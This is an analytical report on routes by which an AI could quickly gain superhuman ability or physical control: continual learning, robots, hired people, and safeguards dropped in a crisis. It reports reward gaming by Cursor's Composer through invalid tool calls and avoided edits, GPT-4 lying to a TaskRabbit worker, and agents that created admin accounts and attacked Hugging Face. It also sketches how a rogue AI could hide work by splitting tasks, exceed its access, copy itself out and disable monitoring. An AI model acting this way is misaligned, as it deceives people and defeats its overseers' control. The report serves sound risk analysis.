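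Developers hope that enough practice on checkable tasks will produce skills that carry over to everything else, but how far this works is uncertain. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that this kind of training might need a million times more compute to give a gain like the step from one GPT generation to the next. Ord based the estimate on OpenAI's early reasoning models. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index has kept rising at about the same rate, so progress hasn't stalled, although other improvements may have contributed.

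Training on a model's own output can also make the model worse. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that naively repeating the process makes performance plateau or even degrade. Checking the output helps, but the checker's errors matter more as the problems get harder. Suppose a model solves 10 per cent of a set of problems, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Then about 31 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model solves only 1 per cent of a harder set, that share rises to about 83 per cent.

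A proof checker avoids this problem because it accepts almost no false proofs. No such checker exists for a business plan or legal strategy, especially one better than any expert's. A month of self-made practice could therefore produce superhuman ability in mathematics or programming much more easily than superhuman ability in general.

### Patel's argument for pooled experience

People become good at their jobs largely by doing them. Patel compares how users teach language models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. A language model similarly loses most of what it picked up when a session ends, because its weights stay fixed while people use it.

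*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) argues that solving this problem, which researchers call continual learning, would cause a large jump. Copies of one model could take jobs throughout the economy, learn from them as people do, and combine what they learned. In effect, one AI would be learning every job at once. It might then quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even without better algorithms. None of the copies would have to do AI research, so this route doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement.

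Software can pass on what it learns more completely than people can. An experienced employee has to put knowledge into words before a colleague can learn it, and much gets lost. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies of an AI can share full records of what they did. The copies can even share and average the changes that each experience would make to their weights.

### A million copies for a month

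A developer with a large training cluster could run millions of copies of a model. If one million copies each worked around the clock for a month, their total experience would be:

*1,000,000 × 1/12 year ≈ 83,000 years*

Much of this experience would be repetitive. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps nothing important that the others missed. If the million copies are divided equally among 1,000 occupations, each occupation gets 83 years of raw experience. If learning grows with the square root of the number of copies, 1,000 copies learn as much as about 32 whose experiences don't overlap, which reduces the 83 years to about 2.6.

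The square root is only an illustration, but with it a single system would have two or three years of useful experience in each of a thousand jobs, far more breadth than any person has. In each job, though, it would have less experience than a senior professional. It would exceed the best organisations only if it learned more from each year than people do or could combine the fields in new ways.

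Slow feedback is harder to overcome, because running more copies of a system doesn't make results arrive sooner. A system that gets feedback and updates itself every five hours can correct itself 144 times in 30 days. If results take a week, it can do so only four times, and if they take six months, not at all. It could learn from records of past decisions without waiting, since their outcomes are already known, but Genewein and colleagues caution that observing other people's decisions isn't always enough to learn how to make one's own.

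The last difficulty is merging what the copies learned. Suppose each copy writes 1,000 words of notes a day. A million copies would produce 30 billion words in a month, or about 40 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need:

*6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹⁰ = 2.4 × 10²² operations*

The training cluster in the earlier example, which performs 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, could do this in about six minutes, so computing power is not the problem. The notes would contradict one another and repeat common mistakes, so the developer would need a way to find the useful lessons among them.

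Teaching a neural network something new can also destroy what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that this happens because networks spread what they know across all their weights, and storing something new changes those weights. A comment beneath *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* suggests putting new skills in a removable add-on to the weights, but the commenter isn't sure how well this would work.

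### What deployed models learned by late 2026

Most deployed models don't learn from their users in real time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual process, in which a developer may collect feedback, train a new version, test it and release it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) notes that most providers release a new model only every few months.

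Cursor, which makes a code editor, works much faster. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 12 billion a month. Jain explains the training with a simplified example. A suggestion earns 0.75 points if the user accepts it and loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, and making no suggestion earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward is:

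*0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25*

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated version and collect data for the next update. The model Jain describes made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted only about 1 per cent more suggestions in total. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful but very different from learning a profession.

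Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe similar training for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). Each update uses billions of tokens from real use, and Cursor can release one as often as every five hours. In a comparison of versions, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent. Jackson and colleagues don't claim gains of this size every five hours. Frequent updates are possible, but so far they have slightly improved existing skills rather than added new ones.

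Researchers have also tried to help models learn without changing their weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents build a store of notes from feedback on earlier work. On 24 of the tasks, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 96 attempts without notes and in 22 with one such store. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 13 successes to 19. The notes helped the weaker model more, but both still failed most of the time. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that better notes and longer contexts will make this kind of learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027, even without a theoretical breakthrough.

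Updating an agent's weights may work better than keeping its experience in context. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, compared the two on an adversarial task and found that weight updates helped more with later situations and caused less forgetting. An agent usually gets only one attempt at a real situation, so their system stores each experience and trains on it several times. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), the model learns to choose which of its weights to change for each new text, with a reward based on how much it absorbs and how much it forgets.

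Two other papers train models directly on experience from use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) extracts general lessons from a model's work, trains the model on them, and then uses the trained model to collect better experience. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message, which often reveals what was wrong with the last answer. It trains the model towards the answer it would have given if it had already seen that message. Training on real conversations this way improved how well the model followed instructions without harming its other abilities.

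These methods cover several parts of Patel's scenario, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a system that learns thousands of different jobs and combines the results. According to Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that developers would solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026. The public evidence doesn't support his prediction so far. Patel thinks human-level learning may take five to ten years from late 2025.

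Patel also expects the first versions to be visibly flawed, because companies have an incentive to release improvements quickly. Rivals would then copy the idea and improve it, so no single model would get far ahead. This is plausible but depends on companies releasing what they find. A developer that paused releases could improve such a system in private, and outsiders would see only the finished version.

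Most developers also have practical reasons not to update a model continuously. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists privacy, poor data, forgetting, deliberate data poisoning, and the need to test and reverse updates. Some of these are safeguards that a company could relax under pressure. Patel argues that developers discard most of what their models could learn from serving users. If a developer has stored the records but is not allowed to train on them, the records form a new content overhang, and a change in the privacy rules could make them available in a day.

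### The argument that data is the bottleneck

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects AI to overcome its need for data quickly. Transformer reports his argument that much more efficient learning is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice. An AI that could learn law, games and drug discovery efficiently would probably have a general method for learning, and would need only a little real-world data to apply it to other fields.

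Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Experts know a lot that nobody has written down, and some knowledge depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work aloud. He thinks this would have to continue for months before training could begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that researchers would need more time to learn how to use the data.

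AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, but money can help only up to a point. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for frontier developers, and he says that progress depends heavily on scarce human experts. For example, his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems to design tasks that teach models to resist such attacks. He also warns that building environments too quickly produces poor ones.

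Davidson and Reed are partly talking about different things. A more efficient learner needs fewer examples, but it can't learn a fact that no available example contains. The comparison with a teenager also leaves out the sixteen or so years of seeing, moving and watching traffic before the 20 hours. Still, Davidson is right that brains learn from far less data than current models, so a better method could need much less data than Reed thinks necessary.

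Reed's argument is stronger over a period as short as a month. Davidson expects automated AI researchers to find the efficient method, so the fast version of his account relies on recursive self-improvement. Without those researchers, people would have to find the method first. Even then, some facts can be learned only through real-world trials. One example, from Transformer, is a drug against ageing, whose effects might take 60 years to observe. Learning physical skills also requires data from robots, which is slower to collect than text.

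### Testing a model that keeps changing

Learning from use could weaken safeguards even if it never made a model superhuman. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that government institutes today test fixed models, so their results remain valid until the next update. If a model changed every five hours, it would change four or five times during a 24-hour safety review like the one Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, and the reviewers' results would apply to a version no longer in use.

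The changes can be undesirable. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had used a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid a bad score. It also learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor runs automated tests before it releases each version, but Jackson and colleagues report catching the second problem through monitoring. They changed the reward because the model would otherwise have made fewer and fewer edits.

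## Robots and hired people: acting in the physical world

An AI that escapes human control still runs on chips that people power, cool and repair. To replace those people, or to act outside a computer, it needs robots or other people's help. In thirty days it might gain control of existing machines, but factories couldn't build many more for it. Hiring people would be much quicker.

### How many robots there are

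The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, and it forecasts 655,000 for 2026. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* gives more exact figures of 603,000 installed and about 5.08 million in use. Installations therefore averaged about 50,000 a month, or 1 per cent of the stock. The stock grew by 9 per cent, or about 420,000, so roughly 180,000 of the year's new robots only replaced retired ones, and the net gain was about 0.7 per cent a month.

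Counts of humanoid robots vary widely. IFR's figure for 2025 is about 7,000 sold, which covers only full-size models for commercial and professional work (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Denain and Rivière put that year's production at about 16,000 (*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, report for Epoch AI, 2026).

One research firm counted 19,100 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). Another, Counterpoint Research, counted over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 from China alone (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). Different definitions may explain part of the gap, and an industry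 body has a reason to prefer a high number.

Counterpoint's later count, reported in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), is over 38,000 humanoids shipped in nine months, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, or about 5,300 a month. Adding the 16,000 from 2025 gives a stock of roughly 54,000, so one month's shipments at the third-quarter rate are about a tenth of all recent humanoids.

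For the other machines in the table, Denain and Rivière give yearly production and how long it takes to double. If production doubles every *T* months, everything made so far amounts to about *T* / ln 2 months of current output, so:

*one month's share of the stock ≈ 0.69 / T*

| Machine | One month's output | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 50,000 | 1% |
| Humanoids | 5,300 | 10% |
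| Four-legged robots | 6,800 | 7% |
| Drones | 1.3 million | 2% |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 2.8 million | 2% |

The last three shares are somewhat too low, because many older machines have broken or gone out of use. Even so, for every type except humanoids and four-legged robots, an AI that wanted machines within a month would find far more already in use than coming out of factories.

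Internet-connected cars also far outnumber industrial robots, but few can drive themselves. A commenter on *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that Tesla's cars would be fully autonomous if human-level AI existed, since the limit is the AI rather than the number of cars. That may be right about driving, but somebody would still have to load the cars for them to move things around.

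### Why the numbers overstate what an AI could do

Most industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that 59 per cent of new industrial robots handle materials or tend other machines, and 16 per cent weld or solder. An AI that controlled a car plant could use its arms to weld car bodies, or halt the welding, but it could not easily use them to repair a power station.

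Much of a factory's work doesn't involve robots. *Toward deep automation* explains that a product needing 1,000 motions can pass along a chain of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion. The chain does at least as much as 1,000 general-purpose robots working side by side, and more cheaply. But it makes only one product, so a more efficient factory may be less useful for making anything new.

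Humanoids are more flexible in principle, but many of them don't do useful work yet. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* that research institutions bought many of the 2025 models, and other companies use them to generate training data. Carmakers were testing handfuls or dozens per plant. The firm that WAM cites says industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 per cent of shipments in early 2026, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier, but these uses include a lot of greeting and guiding. A group of Chinese theme parks expected to have about 1,000 robots from AgiBot, the largest maker, by the end of 2026, according to Vedomosti, while most work in factories and warehouses was still experimental.

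Robots also break down, and they need charging, spare parts and technicians, nearly all of whom are human. AgiBot told the Global Times (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026) that long-term maintenance is an entirely separate challenge from building a working prototype.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The software that controls robots has improved quickly, partly because methods developed for language and images also work for movement. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes systems that learn from recordings of people operating robots remotely and can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Robots can be very reliable at repetitive work. Kommersant's *IFR* reports that a robot at the battery maker CATL fits connectors with over 99 per cent accuracy, and that the American company Figure AI claimed its robots had sorted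 parcels for about 200 hours without human intervention.

Engineers prepared the robots for these tasks. Longer and more varied work is much harder. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, software steers a simulated robot through 50 long household tasks. The winning entry earned 26 per cent of the available credit, even though its makers had trained it on demonstrations of those tasks. The best systems have probably improved since then, but a robot given a new task has no such demonstrations to learn from.

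Small error rates also add up over a long job, as in the earlier example of a ten-step test. A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't correct mistakes, finishes a 100-step repair only 37 per cent of the time. A robot that detects its mistakes and tries again would do much better, but only if the mistakes don't break anything.

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since such jobs already demand spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work if something competent controls them. This is good reason to expect a superhuman AI to get more out of existing robots than current software does, though it would still be limited by their sensors, grippers and batteries.

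### Ways to gain robots within a month

The easiest way for an AI to gain control of robots is for their owners to hand it over. A company that wants its robots to do more could connect them to a better model within days, and competition would give it a reason to do so before thorough testing. LiveNews.co.nz reports that many humanoids still depend on remote human operators. These robots already accept commands from elsewhere, so an AI could replace the operators without hardware changes. AgiBot had built 20,000 robots by September 2026, according to the Global Times. If most of them still work and receive their software from the company, its managers could use one update to change how thousands of robots behave.

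An AI might also take over connected machines without permission. In 2015, two security researchers remotely disabled a Jeep on a motorway, and its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The hacking results of 2026 make it more plausible that an AI could carry out such attacks, but controlling a machine is harder to hide than reading a company's files. People nearby can see a robot misbehave, and they can often press an emergency stop, cut the power or stop charging it. Hijacked machines are therefore better suited to sudden disruption than to weeks of useful work.

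Ordering new robots is slower. To get a whole month's world output, the buyer would have to outbid everyone else for a few thousand machines, most of which can't yet do much, and an order of that size would attract attention. Money would be a lesser obstacle. Unitree, a Chinese maker, sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, according to Binder, and at that price the month's output would cost around $72 million.

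Robot makers couldn't expand production quickly enough to help. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Production is also limited by the supply of reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for the force to lift a limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them, and the world's current supply of the scarcest types would support about 500,000 humanoids a year, or 42,000 a month, even if every other user of these parts went without.

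### Converting car factories

An AI or a government that wanted robots quickly might convert car plants, because cars and robots have similar parts. The United States converted its car industry to war production in the Second World War. The industry made more than three million cars in 1941, but the government ended civilian production in February 1942, and the industry made only 139 cars in all of 1943.

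Stopping car production took weeks, but making complicated weapons took much longer. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant near Detroit in April 1941 and finished the first bomber about a year and a half later. It had completed 56 by the end of 1942, and by 1944 it was making about one an hour. Willow Run was a new plant rather than a converted one, so it shows how long a car company took to learn to make a much more complicated product. Converting an existing plant saves construction time, but engineers must still design and install the tools. The industry also had a head start because it had been taking military orders since 1940.

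Modern conversions aren't much faster. Denain and Rivière cite a Ford plant in Louisville that took eight to ten months to switch from petrol to electric vehicles. They also calculate that, once wartime production was under way, growth in American tank output rose from a factor of 2.57 a year to a factor of 4.47, or about 13 per cent a month. Synthetic rubber output grew slightly faster, at about 14 per cent a month, but the industry took four years to build from almost nothing.

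Drones don't need large factories. After Russia's invasion, Ukraine began making small piloted drones in artisan workshops, and production grew to over two million a year. Denain and Rivière think drone production could grow much faster than humanoid production in the first year after a surge in demand. Even so, more drones already exist than anyone could build in a month.

### The industrial explosion

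So far, people have built the robots. If robots could run the mines, factories and building sites that make robots, growth could feed on itself. Davidson and Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, call this the industrial explosion and divide it into stages:

1. AI directs human workers, for instance by telling each one exactly what to do next. This stage needs only better AI, and might raise physical output about tenfold.
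2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots without human labour.
3. Machines become very small, because small things can copy themselves faster. At the limit, nanotechnology builds objects from molecular-scale parts.

They expect this to follow an intelligence explosion, but robots can build robots without doing AI research, so the route doesn't require recursive self-improvement. Binder reaches similar conclusions while assuming no self-improvement or new technology.

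The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with today's physical technology and abundant AI labour, the first doublings in the second stage would take about a year each. At that rate, the number of robots would grow by about 6 per cent in a month.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. In the fastest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the time until a doubling takes less than a month is:

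*12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 22.5 months*

If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings in the number of robots, the same process takes more than nine years. By then the number of robots would have doubled 20 times, a millionfold increase, so shortages of land or materials would probably have slowed growth first.

Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for the final limit on how fast machines could multiply. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. A population of machines that doubled every three days would grow about a thousandfold in a month, more than enough for a sudden physical takeover. But nobody has the technology for this, and growth would start much more slowly, so someone would have to develop the machines before the thirty days began.

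### Objections about materials, parts and energy

Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar think their estimates are too fast. One objects that robot factories need raw materials, whose prices would rise sharply with demand. Davidson and Hadshar reply that resource shortages have never limited economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways to mine. Another reader answers that for most of history, people lived at the limit of what their land could feed.

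Material shortages matter more to a long expansion than to one lasting a month. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, which uses data on what each American industry buys from the others, estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. It finds that growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the remaining oil, but that scarcer metal ores would slow growth only slightly. Commenters on the paper worry more about advanced chips, whose factories are slow to build. The reply is that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build more chip factories in parallel. Building more factories would help over several years, but not in thirty days.

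The yearly doubling also applies to an economy already designed for growth. Today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder estimates that, from this starting point, overall production would take several years to double even if human-level AI arrived immediately. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor paid at $30 an hour, could pay for itself in about six weeks. This doesn't mean that the number of robots could double every six weeks, because the factories, steelworks and power plants needed to produce them would have to double too.

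Energy also limits growth. A solar panel has to collect as much energy as it took to make before it can supply the energy for a copy, and today's panels take about a year. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* designs a solar grid for speed, with thin panels that last only one year. The grid, which carries power 1,000 kilometres and stores some for the night, would collect the energy used to make it in about ten days. It could double in 16 days, after accounting for the factories that make it and the delays in building them.

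This is the only detailed estimate here of an industrial process that could double within a month, but it generously assumes decades of engineering advances, plentiful robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. It covers only energy. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, which may take longer to copy.

Other readers find even the fastest estimates too slow. They doubt that evolution found the best possible design for a machine that copies itself, and one suspects that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology in a few days with one laboratory. If so, the slow growth in the number of ordinary robots would hardly matter. Nobody can rule this out, because a superintelligence would be far beyond our own minds. But the argument assumes that a machine nobody has built would work almost at the first attempt, and chemistry experiments take time however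 clever the experimenter is.

### People as a quicker substitute

Billions of human workers have the hands, legs, eyes and common sense to drive to an address, open a locked cabinet, replace a faulty part and improvise when the part doesn't fit. An AI that can write an email can already reach most of them.

Hiring is cheap compared with building. At $30 an hour, a full-time worker costs about $4,800 for a 160-hour month. Once its income reached $300 million a year, the rogue AI in the earlier example could employ about 5,200 full-time workers. The world makes roughly that many humanoid robots in a month, and the workers would be far more capable than the robots.

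AI systems have occasionally recruited people. During tests before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, where the model could pay a partner company's staff to restock the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents book people directly for physical tasks. Such hiring therefore requires little technology, though the site's existence doesn't show that agents use it for much.

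An AI could also persuade people to help it without pay. By 2025, models were at least as good as ordinary people at changing opinions. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), people debated either another person or the model. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64 per cent of the cases where one side did better. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that worked best also made models less accurate.

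Getting someone to break the law or their employer's rules is much harder than changing their answer on a political question. In AISI's July tests, for example, an agent pressed a software maintainer, who refused. But an AI can try many people. If only one person in a hundred agrees to a request and the AI asks 500 people, it has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one who agrees. A single engineer with the right keys could also be more useful to it than thousands of strangers.

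Often an AI wouldn't need to persuade anyone. Workers in warehouses and delivery companies already take instructions from software, and managers increasingly follow an AI's advice. If the AI behind those instructions changed its aims, the workers would have no obvious reason to stop. The people who keep data centres running would also go on repairing the AI's machines as part of their normal jobs, as long as they didn't know that anything was wrong. An uncontrolled AI could therefore survive its first month without robots, although it would remain vulnerable to people who found out and switched off the power.

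### How far it could go unnoticed

An AI could hide the purpose of a project by dividing it into small jobs, so that nobody saw more than one harmless step. A courier rarely knows what is in a parcel or why someone wants it moved, and many people work for clients they have never met.

Larger operations leave more traces. Workers talk, banks look for unusual payments, and some platforms check their customers' identities. Suppose each hired person has a 1 per cent chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the job. The chance of at least one report is then about 10 per cent with 10 people, 63 per cent with 100, and over 99 per cent with 500. A report can end the operation only if somebody takes it seriously and connects it with others. OpenAI's staff saw its agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and let the evaluation continue.

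Whether hired workers draw attention also depends on what they do. A group that buys ordinary computers and installs them in rented rooms could look like any small business, while workers who carry weapons or cut power lines would soon attract the police. Within a month, an AI could probably use hired people to gain equipment, access or a place to hide, but it would struggle to replace the industries it depends on before anyone noticed.

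## How likely the routes are within a month

None of the routes is enough for a catastrophe by itself, because more chips don't open a closed network and opening one doesn't make a model smarter. Luuk describes a chain of conditions that would together be enough for a fast catastrophe. For each route, we can ask which of these conditions it could meet within thirty days and which would have to hold already.

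### A chain of conditions

The conditions are:

1. A superhuman system exists.
2. It already knows what it needs to cause a catastrophe, or quickly learns it.
3. It quickly turns that knowledge into control of systems that could do catastrophic harm.
4. Its knowledge and control together are enough for a catastrophe.
5. The system, or whoever directs it, quickly misuses them.

Luuk calls a step fast if it takes anywhere from minutes to a couple of weeks, so two of the longer steps would take nearly a month. Luuk also counts time only from when the superhuman system exists, whereas some of the routes have to produce that system first.

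The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a catastrophe could also happen by accident or over many years. The chain also assumes that the system keeps any knowledge and control it gains, but a real system would have to stop people from taking control back. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI deleted the administrator accounts its agents had created and shut the agents down.

The second condition depends on the kind of catastrophe. An AI that only needs to break into computers can test its ideas at the speed of software, but one that needs a new material or weapon has to run experiments, and good reasoning doesn't always replace them. Luuk gives the example of the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012.

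### How much time intelligence saves

In the simulations, an agent picks the best option to test with probability *b*, its skill at choosing, and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the options is useful, a random pick succeeds with probability *r*, so any one pick succeeds with probability *b* + (1 − *b*)*r*. An agent with skill *b*₁ is therefore faster than one with skill *b*₂ by a factor of:

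*M = (b₁ + (1 − b₁)r) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂)r)*

Suppose the two agents have skills of 0.9 and 0.1, and 5 per cent of the options are useful. Then *M* = 0.905 / 0.145, or about 6.2. If half the options are useful, *M* is only 1.7, because the less skilled agent often succeeds by luck. *M* can't exceed *b*₁/*b*₂, which is 9 here, however rare the useful options are.

The simulated speed-ups for these two agents ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. In the table, a digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100.

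| Setting | Time at skill 0.1 | Time at skill 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, no added useless options | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8× |
| Most knowledge in hand, many useless options | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5× |
| Digital, little knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6× |
| Digital, little knowledge, approval steps | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8× |
| Physical, little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9× |
| Physical, little knowledge, approval steps | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5× |

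Work can take a long time despite a large speed-up. The largest speed-up, 8.9×, comes from a setting where the skilled agent still needs 979 units. Even an agent that always picks the best option needs 902 units in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

If one unit is an hour, a physical test takes about four days. The less skilled agent then needs a year for the physical task, and the skilled agent needs 41 days. The skilled agent would finish within 30 days only if each test took about three days or less. It finishes the digital task in under 11 hours, or just over two days with the approval steps.

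Approval steps therefore greatly reduce the skilled agent's advantage but don't necessarily delay it past a month. The extra 41 hours in the digital setting equal the delay from about two approvals at 20 hours each. Each approval would have to take about two weeks to push the finish past thirty days. Approval steps may protect people more by letting someone refuse than by adding delay, but the simulated approvers never refuse.

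These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The ceiling of 9 comes from choosing skills of 0.9 and 0.1, and nobody knows the right values for a superhuman AI and a human expert. Compared with two much less skilled agents, the speed-up in the physical setting was 55× and 82×. The simulated agent works alone, but many copies could run tests in parallel, which would help much more with software than with slow chemistry experiments. The simulation also doesn't include better instruments, which could shorten the experiments.

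Above all, the model leaves out competitive races, so its simulations can show how much an approval step helps but not how long it would last during a race. In the model, these steps stay in place throughout each run, but a company or government under pressure might remove them halfway through. Luuk recognises that commercial pressure gives developers an incentive to weaken approval steps that cause delay.

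### What each route could supply

| Route | What it could supply within a month | What would have to exist already |
|---|---|---|
| A developer drops safeguards | Control | A superhuman or nearly superhuman model |
| A government has safeguards lifted | Control, perhaps of military systems | The same, in a form that the government can use |
| An AI gets far more chips | A superhuman system made of many copies | A model that completes long projects reliably |
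| People find a better method | A superhuman system | A nearly finished idea that needs little retraining |
| A system learns from use or practice | Knowledge, and superhuman ability where feedback is quick | A working way to combine what the copies learn |
| An AI gains robots or hired people | Control in the physical world | An AI able to plan and pay for the work |

Dropping safeguards could most easily happen within a month, but it would not make a model superhuman, and no model is publicly known to be superhuman in late 2026. Once a superhuman model existed, dropping its safeguards would probably become the most likely route.

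Extra chips could help meet the first condition within days. The main doubt is whether the copies would work together well enough on long projects. A better method is less likely to fit into a month, unless it is only new software around a finished model. Learning from data is the least likely of these routes to produce general superhuman ability that quickly, but it could produce superhuman programmers, which might be enough for a purely digital attack. Robots would add little, and hired people would mostly help an AI that had already escaped.

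None of the routes guarantees the last condition, misuse. The agents that attacked real organisations in 2026 seem only to have been trying to pass tests, but a superhuman system with an equally narrow aim might do far more damage. Competition could also make misuse more likely by leaving developers less time to find harmful tendencies before release.

### A crisis that lifts safeguards and moves chips

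Two of the fast routes could have the same cause. For example, a developer might finish a model that handles long projects about as well as leading experts. A few researchers might be testing it on a small share of the company's computers, in a closed network where a person approves every outside action, when the government receives a report that a foreign rival is about to use a similar system.

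- In the first week, officials ask the developer to put everything it has into cyber defence. Engineers stop most research and give those chips to the model, which goes from a few test runs to hundreds of thousands of copies.
- During the same week, the copies produce far more requests than people can review. Officials drop the approval rule and connect the model to government and company networks, because it can't repair systems that it can't reach.
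- Over the next three weeks, the copies find flaws, write fixes and create accounts for themselves. Some take access that nobody meant to give them. If they copy the model to outside machines or disable the monitoring before anyone understands what is happening, people may no longer be able to stop it.

The extra chips may satisfy the first condition, and the copies can learn what they need quickly because the task is digital. Officials hand over much of the control voluntarily, so the copies don't have to deceive anyone at this stage. Nobody has to break the developer's rules either, if they allow emergency exceptions.

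A crisis would also make people slower to notice a problem. Even in peacetime, OpenAI needed more than a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. In a crisis, staff would expect strange network traffic and might blame the foreign rival for it. Even if they suspected the model, shutting it down would mean giving up their defences when they most feared an attack.

Several things could still prevent the outcome. The model might fail at long projects, its copies might repeat one another's mistakes, or it might behave well. Engineers could keep the copies on machines they can switch off, and a government could set limits before a crisis. The scenario also assumes that the developer has a model this strong when the crisis comes. But it doesn't require any AI to do AI research, and each human decision in it resembles one that governments or companies have already made under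 pressure.

### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

One way to estimate the chance of this scenario is to multiply the probabilities of its steps, with each probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If the steps share a cause, treating them as independent can make the estimate badly wrong.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a severe crisis in a given year. If there is one, three things each happen with 80 per cent probability: the developer reassigns its chips, officials drop the approval rule, and staff overlook the first warnings. Without a crisis, each happens with 2 per cent probability. Over the year, each therefore has a probability of:

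*0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 9.8 per cent*

Someone who multiplied 9.8 per cent by itself three times would get about 0.09 per cent. The real probability that all three happen is:

*0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ ≈ 5.1 per cent*

The careless estimate is too low by a factor of more than fifty. The inputs are invented, but the same method gives too low an estimate whenever one event makes several steps more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that failures can also become correlated when many institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, and it rejects multiplying capability, autonomy and access as a single formula for all kinds of AI risk.

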